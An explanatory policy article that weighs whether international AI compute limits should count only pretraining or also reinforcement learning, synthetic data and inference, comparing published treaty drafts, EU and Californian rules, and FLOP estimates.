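# Should international AI compute limits cover post-training and inference, or only pretraining?

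## What does an AI compute limit count?

An AI compute limit is a rule that restricts AI by the amount of computation that goes into it. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed writing such limits into an international agreement to prevent any country or company from building an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. The proposals mostly cap the computation used to train a model, an approach that dates from when nearly all of it went into pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers now also make models more capable after pretraining, through reinforcement learning and by letting the finished model work longer on each problem. A limit written for pretraining may therefore miss much of what makes a new system powerful. A wider limit would cover more of it, but could burden everyday use of AI, and inspectors might be unable to check compliance.

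### From pretraining to inference

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it continues a piece of text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and has it predict each one from those before it. Software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses hundreds or many thousands of chips at once.

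Post-training covers all changes to the weights after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the open Olmo 3 models, splits reinforcement learning into a generator, which produces the rollouts, and a trainer, which uses them to update the weights. The generator took most of the time and energy.

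Inference means running a model to produce output without changing its weights, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more inference compute per question.

Developers use inference both to build models and to serve customers. A chip performs the same calculation whether it is generating a rollout for training or answering a customer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference-during-training from inference-at-deployment because they have different consequences for regulation. Development can use a large share of inference. Olmo 3's developers, for example, also ran models to write synthetic data, which is text used to train another model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts that work at about 4.9 million chip-hours for the whole family of models.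 Based on the chip numbers and durations in the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the main pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model took about one million chip-hours. The pretraining chips were faster, so the gap in computation is smaller than the gap in hours, but a limit that excluded synthetic data would still have missed a good part of the project's computation.

### Counting the operations

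The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training a model with N active parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token, and generating text with it takes about 2N FLOP per token. These approximations are good enough for most purposes.

Both figures follow from the arithmetic inside the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, sets out this arithmetic in an appendix. A forward pass, the calculation that turns input into a prediction, takes 2N operations per token because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation, adding another 4N. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only part of their weights for any one token. *Inference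 Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, so N for that model is 5.1 billion.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens and then offers it to the public. The service generates one trillion tokens a day.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
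|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One day of service | 2 × 30 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Average speed of the service | 6 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds | about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Time until the service passes pretraining | 9 × 10^23 ÷ 6 × 10^22 | 15 days |

The example's training figures are close to those of a real model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The result in the last line doesn't depend on the model's size. Because training takes three times as much compute per token as generation, any model's inference compute passes its pretraining compute once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on, which is 15 trillion in this example. A service a tenth as busy would take 150 days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes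 that for systems with very many users, inference compute can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10^24 FLOP. If the limit counts only pretraining, this developer is within it and can add as much reinforcement learning as it likes. If it counts all training, the developer has 10^23 FLOP left. Each rollout token takes about 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to learn from, so that is enough for roughly 400 billion rollout tokens. If the limit also counts inference, the public service would use up the remaining 10^23 FLOP in under two days.

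Some of the errors in these approximations matter more for later stages than for pretraining. The 2N rule leaves out the compute used in relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), this omitted compute equals 2N when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). For a model with a width of 5,000, that means 60,000 tokens. Pretraining texts in 2020 were far shorter, but a reasoning model working on a hard problem can reach such lengths, where the rule understates the compute used.

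An inspector who does not know a model's size can instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the further training of existing models, applies this method stage by stage. One small post-training stage used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, at a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. When the developers used measured values for their larger model in place of a uniform 30%, their estimate of its total compute rose by a factor of about 2.2, so two honest inspectors could disagree by that much about the same run.

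They could also disagree about what belongs in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that there is no agreed standard for "training compute" and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and everything that follows. European Union law is an exception. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on what developers should estimate, and they count synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) reports.

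### Totals and rates, bans and reports

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second, so it executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). International proposals have used both measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and allows it to be expressed in FLOP or FLOP/s.

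A limit on total FLOP suits training because a training run ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so any total that kept counting after release would eventually shut down every service. An inference limit therefore has to be a rate, such as FLOP per day. A rate cap in FLOP/s can apply to a single AI system or to a whole facility. A facility cap restricts everything the chips there could do, including training, so inspectors don't need to determine whether the chips are being used for training or inference. It restrains training only loosely, though, because a slow cluster can reach a large total by running for longer. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates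 a halt to the development of superintelligence.) Limits on inference can also depend on its purpose. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors monitor how much compute a company uses for internal inference, as one of several measures against AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

A threshold in any of these units can trigger very different duties. Existing law mostly uses thresholds to require information and precautions. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A treaty may also ban training above a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would ban training above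 10^24 FLOP and require declaration and approval from 10^22. The example model would need approval but fall just below the ban.

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible obligations, and that stricter rules need higher thresholds. If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money, and evaluators can clear the model afterwards. Under a ban, the model is never trained, so there is nothing to evaluate. A mistake about what the limit counts is therefore more serious in a treaty like MIRI's than in the laws that most of the debate about thresholds has focused on.

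### Why limits began with training

In 2024 there was a strong case for counting training compute, which Heim and Koessler set out in detail. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, from the model's size and the amount of data, so a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. Capability rises fairly regularly with training compute, at least as measured by the model's prediction errors. The largest runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, so the rule affects only a few rich organisations. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. A developer also gains little by using less compute to avoid the rule, because with the same methods less compute yields a weaker model.

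Outsiders can in principle check the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a scientific advisory board, argues for compute as a point of control on similar grounds, because large computing clusters are physical and easier to watch than data or algorithms. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

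Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that the known relationships between compute and capability cover only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They also argued that because many companies fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, a new count each time would create too much paperwork for them.

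The second of these reasons is weaker than it used to be. Ord cites a report that the company xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its 2025 model Grok 4. The third is still a good reason not to count every small adjustment by every downstream company, but it is a much weaker reason not to count a developer's own large post-training run, which happens once per model and on the same sort of hardware as pretraining.

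### How well does training compute track risk?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so any fixed threshold will soon be set at the wrong level. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that when she wrote, no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains from extra computation when it runs. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and a risk index built from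 several measures.

A small model outperforming a larger one does not by itself show that training compute has stopped mattering. Training compute depends on both parameters and training tokens, so a small model trained on very many tokens can use more compute than a large one trained on few. It is harder to dispute that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time. MIRI accepts this and cites an estimate that it falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the training compute needed to match the example model would fall from 9 × 10^23 to 10^23 FLOP in two years.

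Specialised models pose a separate difficulty. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as a systemic risk even though it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The EU AI Act allows designation on grounds other than compute, but a treaty that relied on compute alone would have no way to cover a model below its threshold.

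Heim and Koessler concede most of Hooker's premise. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reply that a crude proxy is good enough for an initial filter, with evaluations to follow. This defence does not extend to a ban. For that, MIRI argues that nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain, so a ban has to rest on something that can be counted in advance. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so it sets its thresholds well below current frontier models. Its draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly to keep the link between compute and capability from changing. Hooker's objection therefore supports a broader treaty, but only if governments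 can police research, which is far from certain.

Counting stages after pretraining would address only part of Hooker's case. It can capture the capability that developers add with computation in those stages, which a pretraining-only limit misses. But better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed under either kind of limit, and a small biology model can be dangerous and still fall below both.

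Views on how much that omission matters have changed since 2024. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord warned in February 2025 that a shift of computing power to inference could derail regulation based on training thresholds. By October he had softened this view, saying that the shift complicates thresholds but that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a great deal of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any compute measure of performance, whereas Ruiloba Portilla, using data up to 2026, finds that training thresholds are still viable. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists positions ranging from rejecting compute thresholds to using them alongside more direct measures of risk, and treats the matter as unsettled.

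Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reads the literature as converging on a middle view that training thresholds are still useful for identifying models that deserve attention but are not enough for a regime on their own. He then rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but he judges none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. An international limit would have to bind that kind of state. The ratings are largely his own, with a second rater checking seven of the twenty.

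## What do published treaty drafts and existing laws cover?

The main published drafts of an international compute agreement all restrict training, but they differ in how much training they allow and what else they count. Among the drafts that specify a ban, the thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run would cost about $700,000 at the lowest threshold and about $700 million at the highest.

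No government wrote any of these drafts. Their authors are independent researchers or work for advocacy groups and, in one case, for the AI company Conjecture. Some drafts have full treaty articles with definitions, while others name a threshold but leave the method for counting compute to be decided later.

### Banning a model by the compute behind it

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets two thresholds. Anyone who develops or uses a system above 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using the system, for both civilian and military purposes. The treaty therefore restricts inference based on the compute used to make a model, not the compute used to run it. A model below 10^24 FLOP may run on any number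 of chips for any length of time, provided its users follow any required safeguards.

Both thresholds depend on "the compute required to develop" a system, but the text doesn't define development. A developer could count only the pretraining run, while an inspector could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed runs. If two states disagreed, the treaty would only have them consult and negotiate. They might also disagree about the unit, because Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and developers now train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. If a 16-bit operation counts as half a FLOP, a developer training in 16-bit could run twice as many operations as the stated limit.

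The ban on possession would be very hard to enforce today. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many. Under Miotti's text, states would have to stop people from keeping copies already on their own computers.

Miotti foresaw that people would get more out of finished models. His treaty has states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and he lists new prompting techniques among the reasons it may need to fall. So if better ways of running a model make it more dangerous, states would respond by permitting less development compute. The treaty also bans human-level AI, regardless of how much compute it took. That clause could cover a modestly trained model that reached human level through heavy inference, but somebody would have to judge whether it had reached that level, and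 a compute threshold is supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

### What MIRI's draft counts as a training run

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, leaves existing models in use and limits only further training. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. Post-training covers any training run that follows a model's pretraining, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

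That last clause reflects the commentary's reason for the post-training limit. A ban on new training does not cover the 50 to 100 large models that already exist, and nobody can stop people from running them because many can be downloaded by anyone. Governments can still prevent large modifications, however. Without a separate limit, the owner of an existing model trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP could add almost another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

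But the definition also covers models pretrained after the agreement begins, so a developer may spend 10^24 FLOP pretraining a new model but only a tenth as much on a later reinforcement learning run. The commentary discusses only the older models and doesn't explain why new ones should have the same limit.

The articles on training also leave unclear whether the compute from several runs on one model is added together. The limits apply to "any" run, so on a literal reading ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be legal, though they total 9 × 10^23. Elsewhere the authors describe the limit as one on total training FLOP, which suggests that they would want the runs added together. The approval process offers some protection, because any run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could refuse the fourth or fifth in a series. (Koopmanschap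 and Barten's table of thresholds gives no approval threshold for post-training in this draft, but the definition of a training run includes post-training, so 10^22 applies to both pretraining and post-training.) However, a hundred runs just below 10^22 would need no approval and would total nearly 10^24. A treaty text would need to say that runs on the same weights count together.

The draft has no explicit rule for rollouts, but its definitions suggest that they count. Reinforcement learning is a training run, and the draft measures a run by its number of mathematical operations. Generating attempts is part of the run, so those operations belong in the total even though the chips are performing inference. But a developer could argue that only the trainer "optimizes" anything and that the generator just supplies it with material, especially if the two run on separate machines. Accepting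 that argument could exclude a large part of the compute from the count, and probably would have for Olmo 3.

The compute used to generate synthetic data probably falls outside the limit. A model that writes text for another model to learn from doesn't change its own parameters, so it isn't in a training run, and the definitions don't add its compute to the run that later uses the text. The same goes for distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, so only the compute used to train the student counts.

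Under the draft, a developer must give inspectors supervised access to all of the training data and code before any run above 10^22, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. The draft includes data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the list could cover how a developer makes its synthetic text, but the draft would not limit the compute used to make it.

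MIRI's draft defines the unit of compute more carefully than Miotti's. It counts either the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Developers therefore can't lower their count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and each 32-bit operation counts as more than one.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries another version of the draft. Its Article II defines training and post-training in the same way as the first version. Its Article IV has a looser approval process, under which a run may go ahead if the international agency neither responds to a report within 30 days nor asks for more time. Both versions allow exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these can include runs above 10^24 FLOP.

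### Counting everything that fed into a model

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the broadest counting rule in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025. The essay proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and inference at 10^20 FLOP/s, and its appendixes define both in terms of a "compute causal graph".

An accountant builds the graph by starting from a model's output and working backwards. An earlier computation belongs in the graph if a different result there could have changed the output, and the accountant should assume that it belongs unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. Where a computation used the outputs of other AI models, the accountant traces those models back in the same way. The tracing stops where a human made a significant change to the input. A model's training compute is all the compute in the graph of its network,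 including data preparation, pretraining and fine-tuning.

Aguirre's definition settles most of the questions the other two drafts leave open. Rollouts count because they affect the weights, and unsuccessful ones count too, since a different result would have led to a different update. Synthetic data also counts, as does the training of the model that generated it. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a teacher that was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The small model's total is 10^25 FLOP on the reading of MIRI's definitions above, but at least 5.1 × 10^26 under Aguirre's, which is more than half the cap. If the small model were trained on the outputs of two unrelated teachers, each trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would exceed the cap even though neither teacher did.

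Under the rule, a company that trains each new model on text from the last one would have to count the training compute of every earlier model in the chain, so the total could only grow. Eventually even a small new run would exceed the cap. Ordinary web text raises a similar problem, because AI models now write some of it. Taken literally, the rule would add the training compute of every model that wrote a noticeable part of the data, unless a person had significantly changed the text. Developers have no way of knowing most of this. A treaty that adopted the rule would need to limit it, perhaps to data that a developer deliberately generated or bought.

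Aguirre makes one large exception by not counting the compute used to train models that a developer discards on the basis of human judgement. A team could train twenty versions, have an employee choose the best and report only the compute used for that one. If software made the same choice, all twenty would seem to count, because a different result in any of them could have changed which one was chosen. The exception keeps ordinary research failures out of the total, but it also gives developers a reason to have a person sign off on choices that software actually made.

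*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to measure the total computation used to train a model by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it, and the receipt would stay with the result. Anyone holding the final weights could add up the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started. The total would automatically include every later round of training, but it would include the computation used to generate synthetic data only if receipts stayed attached to text as well as to weights. The hardware does not exist yet, and the authors expect it to need several years of research.

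### Limits on running a model

Keep the Future Human defines the rate of inference through the same graph. Each output has a total amount of compute behind it, including all the training. The rate is the difference between the totals for one output and the next, divided by the time between them:

rate = (compute behind output 2 − compute behind output 1) ÷ time between them

Training compute appears in both totals and cancels out, leaving only the compute used to produce the next output. A system that spends 10^22 FLOP on each answer and gives one every 100 seconds runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the cap. About 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would reach that rate.

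It is unclear how this would apply to a large commercial service. Two customers' conversations don't affect each other, so by the definition each is a separate series of outputs with its own very low rate. But the appendix also offers an approximation for a model running steadily, which uses the total speed of the cluster as the rate. A company that served millions of separate customers from 200,000 H100s would comply under the definition but break the rule under the approximation. A safety limit should restrict how much computing power can work on one problem, and the definition seems closer to that. It would also treat a group of AI agents that read each other's work as a single system. However, the approximation would be far easier for an inspector to check.

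*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti later wrote with three co-authors, also limits speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it sets a ban above 10^27 FLOP and a maximum speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, and requires licences from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. It has no separate FLOP threshold for post-training. Instead, a developer needs a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, which would cover an effective change that uses too little compute for a FLOP limit to catch. This rule is difficult to apply because someone has to establish that the model's capabilities increased.

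The two plans share a training cap, but their speed limits would affect training differently if inspectors applied them to whole clusters. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, while one running at 10^19 FLOP/s takes more than three years. Few developers would wait that long, so much of the restriction on training in *A Narrow Path* would come from its speed limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten's table puts all the speed thresholds in the same two rows, although they restrict different things. Aguirre would limit a single model's inference to 10^20 FLOP/s. His lower threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s, applies to clusters of connected chips, and a faster cluster would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. MIRI would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. This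 threshold doesn't limit how fast the chips may run.

MIRI's draft has no cap on inference because Scher and colleagues think inspectors can tell whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They also argue that controls on inference would be more invasive, and that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. But they write that an agreement would have to control inference as well as training if developers train a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that can automate much of AI development.

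The draft would nevertheless give inspectors considerable power over the chips that run models. Its technical body could restrict the connections between chips, their speed or their numerical precision, so that a facility could run a model but not train one. If inspectors could not confirm what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. According to the commentary, the draft's restrictions on research extend to inference algorithms. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other techniques that do not change the weights.

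A rule meant only for training can end up limiting inference too. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several mechanisms, including offline licensing, under which each chip can perform a set number of operations before it stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence. Their aim is to prevent large training runs. But a simple counter on a chip would count operations of every kind, so a company answering customers' questions would use up its allowance too. The authority could automatically renew licences for chips that serve customers, but it would need some other way to identify those chips.

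### Drafts that leave the count open

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not define which stages of training their limit should include. They also seem less committed to a number than Koopmanschap and Barten's table suggests. The table lists them as proposing a strict ban above 10^25 FLOP, but their own discussion of thresholds gives 10^25 as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals and describes it as a level that triggers closer scrutiny. They explain that an expert panel could revise a threshold by running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

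In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a compute threshold but don't give a figure. A network of national AI safety institutes would set the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also post-training and inference, and they call finding the best method a priority.

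Leaving the question open does less harm in their treaty than it would in a ban, because passing the threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, including tests during development. States would have to pause the work only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. But if an institute counted compute too narrowly, a dangerous model might never be audited. Governments would also still have to argue about the definition later.

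The same review describes other designs. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models using more than 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI proposes criteria based on a model's parameter count and expected capabilities as well as a compute threshold. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others uses levels of tolerable and unacceptable risk instead of a numerical threshold.

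### What existing laws count

Domestic laws don't cap compute, but they have more precise rules for counting it than most of the treaty drafts. The EU's AI Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties.

The word "cumulative" needed interpretation. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommended counting by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's weights, and excluding computation only on stated criteria. It argued that pretraining compute had become a weaker guide to capability, and that companies update their models so often that it is hard to say when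 a new one begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. A treaty would be much harder to amend than guidance of this kind.

The Commission's guidelines count fine-tuning and synthetic data, and they also make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for it as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than thirty times what MIRI's draft would allow for post-training. A relative test suits the Commission's purpose of deciding who is responsible for documenting a modified model. It would suit a ban less well, because it permits more additional training for larger original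 models.

The United States has used a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above it, until his successor rescinded the order. California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and again in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer above the threshold must publish information about its model and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies have further duties.

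New York's RAISE Act also started from a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. The earlier version is still a useful precedent for a treaty because it covers distilled models without tracing all the computation that went into the teacher model.

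These laws weaken the argument that a limit should cover only pretraining because later stages are too hard to define. Lawmakers in the EU and California have written definitions that include those stages. But the definitions haven't been tested against a government determined to evade them, and none covers the compute that customers use after a model's release.

The table sets out what each text counts or restricts.

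| Text | Threshold and effect | Post-training | Synthetic data and distillation | Running a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, safeguards above 10^21 | Unclear: "compute required to develop" | Unclear | Banned for models above 10^24; no limit on the amount below it |
| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22 | Counts, with a ban on runs above 10^23; rollouts probably count | Probably not counted, but inspectors see the data | Allowed for existing models, on monitored chips |
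| Keep the Future Human | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, registration above 10^25 | Counts | Both count, including the teacher's training | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, licence above 10^25 | Licence for changes that increase capability | Not listed | Maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP as an example | Not defined; chip receipts would include it | Not defined | No cap, but chip budgets could restrict it |
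| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits above a level set by safety institutes, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Left to the institutes | Left to the institutes | Left to the institutes |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Duties above 10^25 FLOP | Counts | Synthetic data counts | Not counted after release |
| California's SB 53 | Duties above 10^26 operations | Counts | Not specified | Not counted after release |

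## How much capability does post-training add, and at what compute?

Limiting only pretraining compute leaves a serious gap only if developers gain substantial capability after pretraining. In reasoning models, much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did when Heim and Koessler recommended not counting it.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

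Each cycle begins with a batch of tasks that software can mark. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 mathematics problems per batch in its basic setup and had the model attempt each one 16 times, producing 768 rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens each. A program scored every answer, and the trainer compared each rollout with the others on the same problem. If four of the 16 attempts were right, the average score would be 0.25, so the right attempts would be 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. The generator receives the new weights, and the cycle repeats. The study's longest run went through 7,400 updates.

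A problem that the model always or never solves contributes nothing, because every attempt gets the average score. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped such problems from the update. They also permanently removed any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time.

Generation takes a larger share of a run's compute when the developer discards more rollouts. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if the developer trains on every rollout once. If the developer trains on only one in ten, the run generates ten tokens for each one used in training, and generation's share rises to 77%.

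| Rollouts the trainer uses | Generation, per token learned from | Learning | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2N | 6N | 25% |
| One in three | 6N | 6N | 50% |
| One in ten | 20N | 6N | 77% |
| One in fifty | 100N | 6N | 94% |

Hard problems waste the most rollouts. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no success. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 hours of H200 chip time on three models to find the best way to divide a budget of rollouts. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, at about 512 in one set of runs. On hard problems, the extra attempts helped because they included rare successes.

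Scoring rollouts can also use inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the computation for evaluating rewards, along with rollouts and weight updates. If a second model of the same size reads every rollout to grade it, grading adds another 2N per token. Inference then makes up 87% of the run's compute when the trainer uses one rollout in ten. MIRI's draft would miss most of the compute in such a run if inspectors accepted that only the trainer's computation counts.

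An inspector who estimates compute from chip-hours could overcount the operations in a reinforcement learning run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generating outputs uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, an inspector who applied the pretraining figure to a reinforcement learning run would count twice as many operations as the chips performed.

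### Post-training's share of the total

Few developers have published figures that allow a comparison of post-training and pretraining compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. If that percentage compares chip-hours, the share in FLOP was probably smaller, because reinforcement learning had lower chip utilisation than pretraining.

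The same paper cites OpenAI as reporting that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI as reporting a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures don't give reinforcement learning's share of total training compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) is also little help in estimating that share, because it measures the model's reinforcement learning in training steps without giving the number of operations per step.

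The highest share attributed to a developer is for the code editor company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model. The post claims that this is now true of frontier developers generally, and cites DeepSeek-R1 among its evidence. But R1-Zero's share was under 4%, and a specialised coding model is weak support for a claim about the whole industry.

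The other figures are outside estimates. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training, reportedly about half of its total compute, at roughly 10^26 FLOP. That is a thousand times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, the gains between them came from post-training and how OpenAI ran the models.

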